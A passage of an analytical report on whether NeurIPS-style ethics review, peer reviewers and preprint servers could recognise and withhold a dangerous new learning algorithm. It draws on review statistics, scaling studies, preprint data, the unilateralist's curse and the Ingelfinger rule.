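| 2021 | 265 | 2.9% | One rejected, eight accepted on conditions |
| 2022 | 474 | 4.4% | Rejection or conditions recommended for four |
| 2023 | 502 | 3.8% | None in the chairs' account |
| 2024 | 958 | 5.5% | None in the conference's fact sheet |
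| 2025 | Not in the fact sheet | – | None in the fact sheet |

The jump after 2020 comes partly from a rule change. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that the conference began assigning ethics reviewers to every flagged paper, even one with little chance of acceptance on technical grounds, whereas the pilot had been more selective. Reviewing more papers would explain a lower rejection rate in 2021, but not the fall from four rejections to one, since broader review should catch at least as many bad cases. The numbers are too small to show that the chairs had become more lenient.

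All eight papers that the chairs accepted on conditions in 2021 eventually got in. The one rejected paper was turned down partly because the programme chairs and the ethics chairs concluded that its authors could not realistically make the necessary changes before the deadline for final versions. A separate track for datasets and benchmarks (the data and tests that researchers use to train and compare systems) joined the process late that year. Its reviewers flagged ten papers, and the track rejected one of them partly over ethics. The table leaves out these ten papers but includes the track from 2022 onwards.

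Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, reported 419 flagged papers in the main track and 81 in the datasets track, 500 in total. A year later, NeurIPS (2023) gave 362 and 112 for 2022, which add up to the 474 in the table. Neither page explains the difference. According to Luccioni and colleagues, the ethics chairs confirmed problems in 31 of the 81 datasets papers. They considered four severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance, but left the final decision to the track's chairs.

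The accounts for later years are mostly about workload. NeurIPS (2024) reported that reviewers had flagged 958 of 17,491 submissions and that 377 people had served as ethics reviewers. If each flagged paper had received two ethics reviews, as the organisers intended in 2021, each ethics reviewer would have written about five on average. NeurIPS (2025) listed 641 ethics reviewers. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes the main track's decisions at some length, including rejections of highly rated papers, without mentioning ethics review. None of these accounts shows how often the conference has rejected papers on ethical grounds since 2022.

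Ethics review rarely led to a recommendation to reject at the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scientific society for language processing. Its ethics chairs reported on their year in ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024). Reviewers had flagged 391 papers, but the chairs screened these and found only 75 that needed a full ethics review. Of the 56 papers with reported results, one had no issue, 24 had minor issues and 27 had major ones. The committee recommended rejecting the other four.

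### What reviewers flag

NeurIPS asks reviewers who flag a paper to choose the kind of concern from a list. Some papers fall under more than one kind. The counts below are for the main track.

| Concern | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | 34 | 47 | 122 |
| Privacy and security | 51 | 63 | 91 |
| Inadequate evaluation of data and algorithms | 22 | 35 | 83 |
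| Inappropriate applications and impact | 52 | 47 | 76 |
| Research integrity, such as plagiarism | 47 | 56 | 63 |
| Responsible research practice | 30 | 30 | 61 |
| Legal compliance | 28 | 17 | 39 |
| Breach of the code of ethics | – | – | 53 |

The increase in 2023 is hard to interpret. In 2022, reviewers flagged 80 papers without choosing a heading and another 38 under "I don't know". The conference then removed both options and made reviewers choose at least one area, which would have raised the other counts even if nobody's concerns had changed. NeurIPS took a drop in the overall flag rate, especially for datasets papers, as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. That now looks too optimistic, because the overall rate reached a new high the following year.

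Bengio and colleagues give examples that are mostly about data and applications. Reviewers worried about systems that could generate fake text, faces or voices, and about facial recognition in criminal justice. They found authors still using Tiny Images, an image dataset that its creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. Other authors described attacks on systems in public use but had not properly warned the people who ran them. Some papers raised questions about the treatment of the workers who had labelled the data.

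None of the headings or examples mentions general capability or learning algorithms, except for one heading that mentions algorithms in asking whether authors evaluated their work properly. A reviewer could have flagged a powerful new learning method under "inappropriate applications and impact", and this would not be visible in the totals, but the chairs don't describe such a case in any of their accounts.

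If someone flagged the cortex paper, it might not reach anyone equipped to judge it. In 2021, software matched papers to ethics reviewers by area of expertise. Of the 105 reviewers, 92 knew about discrimination and bias, and 47 knew about inappropriate applications (the conference's example was human rights). The conference had no category for people who study whether a more efficient learner could lead to uncontrollable AI. The reasons for the flag might also get lost. Luccioni and colleagues found that the 2022 form let technical reviewers explain a flag only by choosing a heading, so ethics reviewers sometimes couldn't find the problem.

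NeurIPS recognised part of the difficulty in its 2023 guidelines, which observe that most papers present general-purpose methods, such as optimisation algorithms, whereas ethical problems are easier to see in finished applications. Real-world effects also often build up over many papers, so it is hard to blame any one of them. The remedies in the guidelines fit narrower cases. When a paper demonstrates its method on a harmful task that is incidental to the research, NeurIPS suggests replacing the task, for instance by classifying birds instead of people's ethnicity. If a paper presents a new way to attack AI systems, its authors should offer defences. Testing the cortex group's rule on birds would not make the rule any safer.

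The conference also honours work on how brains learn. In 2025 it gave its Sejnowski–Hinton Prize to a 2016 paper by Timothy Lillicrap and three colleagues. Standard backpropagation sends errors backwards using the same connection strengths that carried signals forwards, and neuroscientists don't know how a brain could arrange this. Lillicrap's group showed that a network can learn when the backward connections have fixed, random strengths. NeurIPS calls this the first biologically plausible solution to the problem. Nobody has shown that the paper was dangerous, and a reviewer who flagged similar work would be objecting to something the field regards as an achievement.

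### How reliable are the flags?

The best evidence on reliability comes from a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two independent committees to see how consistent its decisions were. Bengio and colleagues report that one set of committees flagged 23 of these papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, with only three papers on both lists.

If the committees had flagged papers at random, the expected overlap would have been

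882 × (23/882) × (22/882) = (23 × 22)/882 ≈ 0.6 papers.

The actual overlap was about five times that. Random flagging would produce three or more shared papers only about 2 per cent of the time, so the committees were probably responding to something in the papers. They were still very inconsistent: a paper flagged by the first committee had only a 3 in 23 chance, or 13 per cent, of being flagged by the second. With such small numbers, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between about 3 and 34 per cent.

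Many of the flags were false alarms, so the experiment doesn't show that a committee misses 87 per cent of the papers with ethical problems. Some reviewers had flagged papers for poorly presented results. Others had reported plagiarism, which the form mistakenly listed as an ethical issue but which was a matter for the programme chairs. If one committee flags a harmless paper and the other doesn't, that counts as a disagreement in the experiment, even though the second committee made the better decision.

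Bengio and colleagues' percentages allow a rough correction. They imply that, among all flagged papers with two ethics reviews, both ethics reviewers saw an issue in about 39 per cent and only one did in about 26 per cent. If the same proportions held for the 23 papers on the first list, about nine had a problem that both reviewers would recognise, and about 15 had one that at least one reviewer would. If the three shared papers all had real problems, the second committee would have caught three of the 9 to 15 problem papers that the first had found, or 20 to 33 per cent.

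That is better than 13 per cent, but it would still mean missing at least two-thirds of them. The figure may also be too high, because somebody had already noticed a problem in these papers, and problems in papers that nobody flagged may be harder to see.

Reviewers on the same committee seldom flagged the same paper either, and only eight papers across the whole conference received flags from more than one reviewer. The programme chairs knew that reviewers were missing problems, because they found more papers that should have gone to ethics review when they searched the submissions late in the process for withdrawn datasets and for words connected with surveillance or generated faces and voices. The organisers ran a similar search in 2022, and false alarms were also common that year. Luccioni and colleagues found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of the 419 papers flagged in the main track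 and in 50 of the 81 flagged in the datasets track.

Keyword searches work for these problems because people know the name of the dataset or technology. A search for "learning algorithm" would return a large share of the conference's papers.

### Education and its limits

Bengio and colleagues describe the reviews as "educational, not prohibitive" and say that their goal was to prompt reflection rather than police submissions. Given that goal, it made sense to assign ethics reviewers even to papers that were likely to fail on technical grounds, because a rejected author can still learn from the comments. Luccioni and colleagues likewise wanted to inform authors without penalizing technically important research.

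By this standard the process has had some success. Ethics reviewers assessed 250 of the flagged papers in 2021. They often recommended a fuller discussion of limitations or possible harms, and sometimes asked for a different dataset, extra experiments or restrictions on sharing data and code. Some authors said the comments had helped, and they made significant improvements to their papers. The eight conditional acceptances are the clearest successes, because the authors had to make specific changes before the conference would publish their papers.

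Authors replied to 140 of the 452 ethics reviews submitted in 2021, or 31 per cent. Those who didn't reply may still have followed the advice, because they could revise a paper without writing back. Many also had little reason to reply, because the ethics reviews arrived after the initial period for author responses, and authors withdrew 29 per cent of the flagged papers, compared with 20 per cent of submissions overall.

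The conference accepted 16 per cent of flagged papers, compared with 25.6 per cent of all submissions. It rejected only one paper explicitly on ethical grounds, and the gap could arise because reviewers were more likely to flag papers they already disliked. For about a third of the papers with two ethics reviews, the reviewers disagreed about whether the authors had adequately acknowledged an issue.

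Ethics review is a very weak barrier to publication. In 2021 it stopped one of 9,122 main-track papers, because the authors could not fix the problem in time. That case gives the programme chairs a loose precedent for refusing a learning rule if they became convinced that it was seriously dangerous and that no revision could make it safe. They would have to decide within a few weeks, probably based on one reviewer's flag, and they have never mentioned this kind of harm in their accounts of the process.

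Ethics review may have had more effect through the institutions that copied it than on the papers it flags. Luccioni and colleagues report that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford set up internal reviews to help decide which projects to approve, and cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus. These reviews happen early enough to change what the researchers do.

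## Could reviewers recognise a dangerous learning algorithm?

If NeurIPS dropped its exemption for generic algorithms and told reviewers to flag any learning method that could make very capable AI cheap, they would have a few weeks to find such a paper among more than 20,000 others. The method might have been tested only on small problems. Nobody has measured how well reviewers would do this, but there is evidence about a related skill, predicting which papers will matter. The skills differ because many influential papers are harmless, but a reviewer who can't see that a method is important is unlikely to see that it is dangerous.

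### How well reviewers foresee importance

In 2014 the programme chairs of NeurIPS, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, one committee accepted 43 and the other 44, but only 22 were accepted by both. Two committees choosing at random would have agreed on about a quarter of their acceptances, so these did better than chance, but not by much. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment at a much larger conference, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports their finding that a second committee would again have changed about half of the accepted papers.

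Disagreement alone doesn't show that reviewers are bad judges of importance, because they may simply value different things. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, therefore went back to the 2014 papers after seven years and compared the reviewers' scores with the number of citations each paper had received. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores predicted citations perfectly, and 0 that they didn't predict them at all. (The calculation uses the logarithm of the citation count, so that a few hugely cited papers don't dominate.)

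| What reviewers scored | Papers | Correlation with later citations |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 414 accepted | 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero |
| Potential for major impact | 414 accepted | 0.16 |
| Confidence in their own review | 414 accepted | 0.25 |
| Quality | 680 rejected | 0.22 |

The impact score is the closest to the judgement required for a hazard screen. Reviewers had to say whether a paper was "different enough from typical submissions to potentially have a major impact". Their answers account for less than 3 per cent of the variation in citations among accepted papers. The reviewers' confidence predicted citations better, perhaps because people feel surer about clearly written papers and also cite them more. If so, confidence scores wouldn't help much in spotting a dangerous idea in a paper that is hard to understand.

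These numbers are a slightly unfair test of the reviewers. The quality score was not meant to predict influence, and citations miss much of what happens in industry. Most accepted papers also have high scores, and this narrow range makes any correlation look weaker. Reviewers did somewhat better with the rejected papers, and Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the process was good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones.

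The reviewers still rejected some very influential work. Several rejected papers later collected hundreds or thousands of citations, and one became the third most-cited of nearly 1,100 accepted and rejected papers. Rejection didn't keep such work from readers. Of the 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace, 427 appeared at other venues, some within months, and the rest were online without a venue. Another 584 rejected papers could not be traced. Some may have disappeared, and others may have changed their titles.

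### Gains that appear only at scale

Reviewers may also miss an important method because the evidence for it doesn't exist yet. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To explain this estimate, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues undid well-known improvements in small models, one at a time, and measured how much more computation the models then needed to reach the same performance (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). Most of the improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the change of network design described below, reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

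Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the missing gains to innovations that help more as the computing budget grows. The main one is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which dates from 2017. It replaced an older design called the LSTM (long short-term memory). In both designs the error falls towards a floor as developers spend more computation, C, on training. The part above the floor is roughly aC^−α for the LSTM and bC^−β for the transformer, where a, b, α and β are constants found by experiment. A transformer can match an LSTM that used computation C while spending only C/f(C), and setting the two errors equal gives

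f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

In the experiments, β was larger than α, so the last exponent is positive and the transformer's advantage, f, keeps growing with C. The advantage was about 8-fold at an easy performance target and 29-fold at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that it was about 77-fold at 2017 computing budgets and would have been about 350-fold by 2023, even for an early version of the transformer.

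Their other example would have been even harder to spot. Developers must divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training data. An influential rule from 2020 favoured larger models, and a better rule from 2022, known as Chinchilla scaling, gave more weight to data. The two rules are about equally efficient at the sizes on which researchers had tested the first, but at 2023 budgets the second cuts the computing needed by a factor of 3.7. A reviewer looking at small experiments would have had no reason to think the new rule mattered. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods might even do worse than the standard method at small sizes and better at large ones. Most reviewers would read a paper on such a method and conclude that the idea had failed.

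An advantage that appears only at large scale is still relevant to Byrnes's worry about a method that needs hardly any hardware, because what counts as small varies enormously. Byrnes's guess of about 2 × 10²² operations is slightly more than the 1.3 × 10²² that Gundlach and colleagues use as the 2023 budget. Their measurements start at 10¹⁶ operations, which one H100 chip could perform in about half a minute. A method could therefore look ordinary in a paper's experiments and still be powerful on hardware that a small company could afford.

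The larger figures are less certain because none of the test models had more than 29 million connection strengths. The 2023 estimate extends the trend far beyond the measured range, so a small error in either exponent would change it a lot. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap. The study measures computation rather than sample efficiency, and a method that needs less data might behave differently.

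It is also somewhat encouraging for reviewers that Gundlach and colleagues found the difference between the two designs using only small models, by training each at several sizes and comparing the slopes. A conference could ask authors who propose a new learning method to do the same, which would take little extra work. However, Gundlach and colleagues already knew which designs to compare, and decades of work had gone into making both run well. A new rule based on the cortex might not work at all in larger networks until somebody had solved several other problems, and until then there would be no slope to measure.

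### One paper among 21,575

Even skilled reviewers would struggle with the numbers. The main track of NeurIPS received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025. Suppose that exactly one of them described a dangerous learning algorithm, that reviewers had an 80 per cent chance of flagging it, and that they wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the others. On average:

- False flags: 21,574 × 0.01 ≈ 216
- Correct flags: 1 × 0.8 = 0.8
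- Share of flags that are correct: 0.8 / (0.8 + 216) ≈ 0.4 per cent

About one in 270 flagged papers would actually be dangerous. If a dangerous paper turned up only once in ten years, the figure would be about one in 2,700.

An 80 per cent detection rate is also generous. As a rough check, suppose that reviewers' impact ratings and the true importance of papers both follow a bell curve, with the correlation of 0.16 found in 2014. Reviewers who flagged the 1 per cent of papers they rated highest would catch the most important paper of the year about 4 per cent of the time. To catch it 80 per cent of the time, they would need a correlation of about 0.74. In 2014 the average quality scores that two committees gave the same papers had a correlation of only 0.55. The 0.16 comes from accepted papers alone and may be too low for all submissions, but the true figure would have to be far higher to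 support an 80 per cent detection rate. Committees have also disagreed widely over which papers to flag for ethics review.

How much the false flags matter depends on what happens to flagged papers. A conference that refused them all would reject 216 harmless papers for a good chance of stopping one dangerous one, and its members would not tolerate that for long. If flagged papers only got a closer look, 216 would be manageable, since NeurIPS reviewers flagged more than four times as many for ethics review in 2024. A second panel with the same error rates would clear all but about two of the harmless papers, and nearly one in four of the remaining flags would be correct. The chance of catching the dangerous paper would fall to 64 per cent, because both panels would have to recognise it.

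That calculation assumes the panels make mistakes independently, which is unlikely. Both would read the same manuscript, and if it contained only small experiments, neither would have the evidence it needed. The second panel would then help only if it ran new experiments or knew something the first didn't.

The number of submissions to NeurIPS is also growing. Paper Copilot's *NIPS statistics* lists 3,240 for 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, when a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would have produced 32 false flags. Submissions have increased more than sixfold since then. The October newsletter from NeurIPS (2026) doesn't give this year's total, but the Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026) reports that submissions to CVPR, the main computer vision conference, rose by 24 per cent to 16,092. The same growth at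 NeurIPS would mean about 26,750 submissions and nearly 270 false flags.

NeurIPS has recruited reviewers about as fast as submissions have grown. It had 1,474 reviewers for 1,678 submissions in 2014 and 20,518 for 21,575 in 2025. But its 2025 chairs warn that recruiting on this scale makes it more likely that inexperienced people will handle a paper. They add that even experienced reviewers may struggle with a new topic while its community of experts is still forming. A working theory of how the cortex learns would probably be such a topic.

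### Why reviewers might notice anyway

Reviewers may do better than all this suggests, because a large jump in sample efficiency would stand out. If a network learned from a hundredth of the usual data, that would be the main reason to publish and would appear in the paper's title, and reviewers routinely check claims of this kind. The H5N1 board had to interpret mutations and ferret results, whereas a reviewer of the learning paper would mostly need to understand one number. The weak correlations from 2014 describe how reviewers rank ordinary good papers, so they provide little evidence of how people would react to a result so far outside the normal range.

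The false alarm rate might also be much lower than 1 per cent. A conference could ask reviewers to flag only papers that claim at least a tenfold saving in data or computation over a well-tuned standard method. Most of the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave less than a twofold saving, so few honest papers should qualify. If one harmless paper in a thousand did, there would be about 22 false flags, and one flag in 28 would be right. Checking flagged papers would also be easier than in biology. Someone could run the submitted code on a fresh problem within days, whereas nobody would want a second laboratory to make a dangerous virus to check whether the instructions work.

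This argument seems right for a finished method with working code, but reviewers would still have to believe the claim. Comparisons between learning methods can easily mislead, because a new method can look excellent when the old one has poor settings. Gundlach and colleagues describe how researchers long thought that plain gradient descent was inherently worse than Adam, a popular refinement, for training transformers, until later work found very little difference with the right settings. In their own tests, multiplying the separate savings from each improvement overstated the total, predicting a 22-fold gain over the LSTM when the improvements together gave only 8-fold. A sensible reviewer who reads about a hundredfold saving will suspect a mistake, and will usually be right. The reviewer would be just as suspicious of a true claim, and might recommend rejecting the paper as unsound without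 anyone considering whether the method was dangerous.

The rule would also change what authors write. They advertise large gains because this helps them get published. If reporting a tenfold gain could delay a paper, some would report a ninefold gain, or present the work as a theory of the brain and leave the comparison for later.

The bigger weakness of a tenfold rule is that it may apply too late. Like the extra question considered for neuroscience journals, it would miss early insights that don't yet beat the standard method. It would catch only the paper that combined them, after the insights had already been published.

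### What evidence would decide it

Researchers could usefully rerun the learning methods that later proved most valuable, at the sizes used in the original papers, and measure how large their advantage was. If most of them already stood out, reviewers would have had something to notice. Gundlach and colleagues provide two cases, which point in different directions. They measured an 8-fold advantage for the transformer at small scale, which would have stood out among changes that mostly gave less than twofold, although they used a modern transformer that includes later improvements. Chinchilla scaling would have looked like no improvement at all. It would take more than two cases to settle the question, though twenty or thirty might be enough.

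NeurIPS could also run an experiment with its reviewers, as it has twice sent papers to duplicate committees. For its 2026 reviews, it designed a trial that randomly assigns reviewers, paper by paper, to work without AI, with a language model and little guidance, or with a language model and more structured guidance. The trial is about using AI in peer review rather than spotting hazards, but the organisers could add a confidential question to a similar trial, asking whether the method might cut the data or computation needed for training tenfold at larger scale. A few years later, other researchers could test the methods in the flagged papers and in a random sample of the rest, then estimate how many valuable methods the reviewers had caught and how many false alarms they had raised.

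Tenfold gains are so rare that one year's papers might not include any, so the organisers would have to count smaller gains as well or pool several years. Even then, reviewers who recognised a threefold gain might miss a hundredfold one. A quicker option would be to add test manuscripts, with reviewers agreeing to the trial but not knowing which papers were tests. Some would describe a real improvement that its developers had not yet published, and others would report an equally large gain produced by a badly tuned comparison. If reviewers flagged both kinds equally often, they would be responding to the claimed gain and not to whether it was real. Telling the two kinds apart would be much stronger evidence that reviewers can recognise a dangerous algorithm, at least for methods that already work.

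## What can a venue withhold once a preprint is out?

Even if reviewers recognised a dangerous learning algorithm, refusing the paper would help only if it kept the algorithm from other people for a useful time. A venue can't do that once a preprint is out. It can still withhold its endorsement and the audience that comes with it. Both matter to authors and affect how many people read a paper, so a late refusal has some effect.

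### The rules on timing

In 2026 NeurIPS let authors submit work that was already on arXiv, the server where most machine-learning researchers post preprints. It asked reviewers not to look for such preprints and warned authors that "aggressive advertising" might break its rules on anonymous review. It also treated preprints and published papers alike when deciding what counted as earlier work. Authors therefore don't need to wait for acceptance to establish that they were first, and if they wait, they could lose the credit to a rival who posts sooner.

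NeurIPS can keep a paper confidential fairly well if its authors haven't already posted it. Reviewers must treat submissions as confidential and may not use the ideas in them until the submissions are public. A rejected paper stays private unless its authors choose, within two weeks, to make it public on the conference's review site. NeurIPS could therefore reject the imaginary cortex group's paper without revealing it, but the group could post it on arXiv the same day.

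The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large machine-learning meeting, doesn't keep even that much control. Its 2027 author guidelines allow authors to post on arXiv during review and schedule the reviews to become public about six weeks before the decisions. For the first two of those weeks, anyone with an account can comment. The guidelines are less clear about when the manuscripts become public, since one passage describes public discussion of all submissions before the decisions and another puts their release afterward. Either way, submitting to ICLR is close to an irrevocable decision to publish, because rejected papers eventually become public with their authors' names, and papers withdrawn after the deadline stay on the site in a public section.

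ICLR also suggests that authors consider an ethics statement if their work raises questions about "potentially harmful insights, methodologies and applications". That wording fits a dangerous learning algorithm better than anything in the NeurIPS code. But an author who followed the suggestion would put the warning in a document that becomes public whatever the chairs decide.

### How many papers are online before the decision?

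In the best full count, *To ArXiv or not to ArXiv*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) checked every ICML 2021 submission and found 36 per cent on arXiv before the review process ended. Of the ICML 2023 submissions that Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) examined in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, more than a quarter were on arXiv before the deadline, and more than half before the authors received their reviews.

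| Papers | Share with a preprint | When |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2021, all 5,361 submissions | 19% | More than a month before the deadline |
| ICML 2021, all 5,361 submissions | 36% | Before the end of review |
| ICML 2023, a sample | Over 25% | Before the deadline |
| ICML 2023, a sample | Over 50% | Before authors saw their reviews |
| ICLR 2017–2025, about 28,000 submissions | 50% | At any time |
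| Four security conferences, 2024–2025, 2,537 papers | 29% | A median of 154 days before the conference |

The 2023 figure probably overstates the share for the whole conference. Su and colleagues studied authors who had submitted several papers and answered a survey, and they kept only papers they could find in a citation database, which would exclude any paper never posted or published. For the ICLR row, Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025) matched submissions to arXiv by title and author in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, so the row includes preprints that appeared after the decision.

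Important papers are probably more likely than average to be online early. Jung and colleagues found that ICLR accepted papers more often when they had a preprint, and Rastogi and colleagues found that authors at the institutions with the most ICML papers were somewhat more likely to post before review. These findings suggest that the share of all submissions posted as preprints understates the problem for a venue worried about the strongest ones, though neither shows that posting makes a paper better.

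Computing researchers don't always post their papers early, however. The security figure comes from *TopVenues* (2026), which looked for preprints only in arXiv's security category and may have missed some filed elsewhere. Even so, most papers at the leading security conferences seem to be published without a preprint.

Neuroscience has no comparable count, but the two theories of cortical learning discussed earlier show how long the delay between preprint and publication can be. Song and colleagues posted their paper on bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology, in May 2022, about 20 months before Nature Neuroscience published it. Payeur and colleagues posted theirs in March 2020, more than 13 months before it appeared in the same journal. Two papers are too few to estimate a rate, but both had been public for over a year by the day of publication, so a refusal then would have been too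 late to withhold them.

### The transformer, step by step

*Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer and is one of the most important papers in recent machine learning, yet a conference could have withheld little of it.

| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 May | Submission deadline for the conference now called NeurIPS |
| 12 June | The authors, most of them at Google, post the preprint |
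| 19 June | Google announces a free code library that includes the model |
| Early September | The conference tells authors its decisions |
| Early November | Researchers at Salesforce, another company, post papers that modify the design |
| 4 December | The conference opens |

By the time the programme chairs could have refused the paper, it had been public for 12 weeks and anyone could download working code. Refusing it would not have delayed anyone who had already noticed it.

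That qualification matters more for ordinary papers. Rastogi and colleagues asked ICML reviewers whether they had come across their assigned papers outside the review process. For papers already on arXiv, reviewers said yes in only 8 per cent of 7,594 responses, although the conference had matched them to papers by interest. The figure was 11 per cent for papers from the most prominent institutions and 7 per cent for the rest. Most preprints are therefore known to few specialists when a venue makes its decision, even though anyone can read them. Refusing such a paper could have a modest effect by keeping it obscure for longer. Refusal would do little to contain a preprint describing an algorithm said to learn from a hundredth of the usual data, because people would share it.

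### Could preprint servers be the gate?

Preprint servers handle most of the alternative routes to publication that worried participants at the WHO meeting in 2025. They have an advantage over conferences because they can act before a paper is public and because most machine learning researchers use the same server.

Preprint servers currently do only light checks. *Everyone Else Does It* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes basic screening, such as for plagiarism or offensive content, with papers typically appearing within a few days. arXiv's volunteer moderators check that a submission is genuine scholarship in the right subject category, and new authors may need an endorsement from an established one. Since October 2025, its computer science section has also rejected review articles and position papers that have not passed peer review. None of these checks is for dual use, but bioRxiv's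 screeners do look for material that might pose a health or biosecurity risk.

Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, tested what a more systematic screen of bioRxiv might find. They searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025 for the names of dangerous agents, laboratory techniques and policy terms, which left 2,361 preprints, or 4.5 per cent. OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 then scored the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria: nine for dual-use research of concern, three for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and five for sensitive practical details such as how to culture or synthesise an agent. The model scored each preprint three times, and Sharma and colleagues flagged those that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

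They flagged 232 of the 1,000. At the same rate, the other 1,361 preprints would bring the total to about 550, or 1 per cent of the whole collection. One flagged preprint studied how bat coronaviruses spill over into other species. That is a legitimate public-health question, but the abstract described how the viruses suppress immunity and infect new hosts.

These numbers reflect worrying language in abstracts, and nobody has shown that the flagged papers are dangerous. Sharma and colleagues didn't have human experts check the scores on a large scale, and they didn't read the methods sections, where the most useful details would be. The scores also depended heavily on the model: GPT-4.1 gave the screened preprints an average of 1.16 across all criteria, while a second model gave them 0.19. GPT-4.1's scores also varied between runs. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance,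 none of the 17 criteria reached 0.8, the usual standard for reliable conclusions, and the criterion on synthesis routes scored 0.33. The paper also labels some criteria inconsistently, using "altered host range" in one place and "enhanced transmissibility" in another, so its breakdown by type of hazard is hard to use.

Sharma and colleagues also scored 500 random arXiv papers to check that the models weren't flagging everything. They expected scores near zero, and the average was 0.001. They were right to treat arXiv as a harmless comparison given what they were looking for, but this means their screen would score a dangerous learning algorithm near zero.

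To screen for learning algorithms, arXiv would need different criteria and a way to handle the volume. It receives more than 20,000 submissions in a typical month, about as many as the NeurIPS main track received in all of 2025. Each month it might face as many false alarms as a conference would in a year, and it relies on volunteers and doesn't review papers in depth. Authors whom arXiv turned away could still post a PDF on a personal page or the code in a public repository, though they would lose some readers.

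### The unilateralist's curse

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It arises when any one of several people, acting alone, can take an action that affects everyone. In the paper's example, a group of scientists accidentally makes an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing would be too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the result at a conference, and soon everyone knows the details.

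Each person in the example estimates whether the action would do more good than harm, and each estimate contains some error. If one person overestimates the benefit by enough, the action goes ahead, even if nobody is reckless. The outcome therefore depends on the most optimistic member, who is likely to be more optimistic in a larger group.

The same reasoning applies to places that publish papers. If there are n outlets and each has an independent chance p of accepting a harmful paper, the chance that at least one accepts it is

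1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of ten outlets independently has a 10 per cent chance of mistakenly publishing the paper, the chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

The outlets can greatly reduce this chance by coordinating. If all ten follow a single decision, it falls back to 10 per cent. If they vote and publish only when at least six are in favour, it falls to about 0.015 per cent. The figure for the vote, like the earlier one for two review panels, is optimistic because it assumes that mistakes are independent. Correlated mistakes would lower the original 65 per cent, though not below 10.

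Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position talk to each other first and, if they still disagree, defer to the group's judgement. An outlet that knows others have refused a paper over its risks should take their refusals as evidence that its own estimate is too optimistic. It often won't know, because venues keep their rejections confidential. A rule that let any one of the ten veto a paper for all the others would be too cautious. If each independently and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of harmless papers, the rule would block 65 per cent of them.

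If even one server doesn't screen submissions, the chance that the harmful paper is accepted somewhere is 100 per cent, however careful and well coordinated the other ten are.

Without a preprint server, even uncoordinated outlets would delay a paper. NeurIPS and ICLR, like most venues, forbid submitting the same paper to two places at once, so a group with a refused paper would have to try the outlets one after another. At four months per attempt, it would take seven attempts, or more than two years, to have an even chance of acceptance. Preprint servers remove that wait for readers, but authors still face it if they want the credit of a formal publication.

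### What the credit is worth

Academic careers depend on that credit, so venues have more power than the dates alone suggest. ICLR's chairs say one purpose of peer review is to help institutions decide who gets jobs, tenure, grants and computing power. When Zhou and colleagues interviewed 15 computing researchers, weaker recognition came up as one drawback of preprints. One participant's former adviser, who had a background in chemistry, saw little value in preprints.

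If authors need a venue's acceptance, the venue can attach conditions to it, including on what they do before they submit. Rastogi and colleagues report that *IEEE Communications Letters*, an engineering journal, didn't allow authors to post preprints before acceptance. CVPR, the computer vision conference, let authors post preprints but stopped them from advertising their submissions on social media during review. These rules protected anonymity or the venue's claim to publish first, and neither was about dangerous results. But they show that authors will sometimes wait if a venue insists.

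### The Ingelfinger rule

Medical journals went furthest. In 1969 Franz Ingelfinger, the editor of the New England Journal of Medicine, announced that the journal would not consider papers whose findings had already appeared elsewhere. Other journals adopted similar rules. Ingelfinger wanted his journal's contents to be new, and his successors also argued that doctors and patients should hear about results only after other specialists had checked them.

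Researchers seem to have taken the rule seriously, though the evidence is complaints rather than measured compliance. Lawrence Altman, a doctor and medical reporter, argued in The Lancet in 1996 that it made scientists afraid to discuss their findings with journalists and slowed the release of information the public needed. The rule exempted talks at scientific meetings, such as the one Fouchier gave in Malta, so it did not stop specialists from sharing findings with each other.

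Journals relaxed the rule as it became harder to defend. They made exceptions for urgent public health findings. Physicists had been sharing preprints on arXiv since 1991 without any obvious harm to their journals, and after bioRxiv opened in 2013, more and more biology journals accepted papers that were already online. In January 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many leading publishers and journals, including Ingelfinger's former one, quickly promised that sharing relevant findings before submission would not count against a paper, because delay could lead to deaths.

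A hazard rule would give editors a better reason for delay than novelty, but they would have to explain that reason to researchers who think the result is useful and safe. The Ingelfinger rule also worked partly because nearly all the journals where a medical researcher might want to publish had a similar rule. If one leading journal had dropped it early, authors in a hurry could have submitted there.

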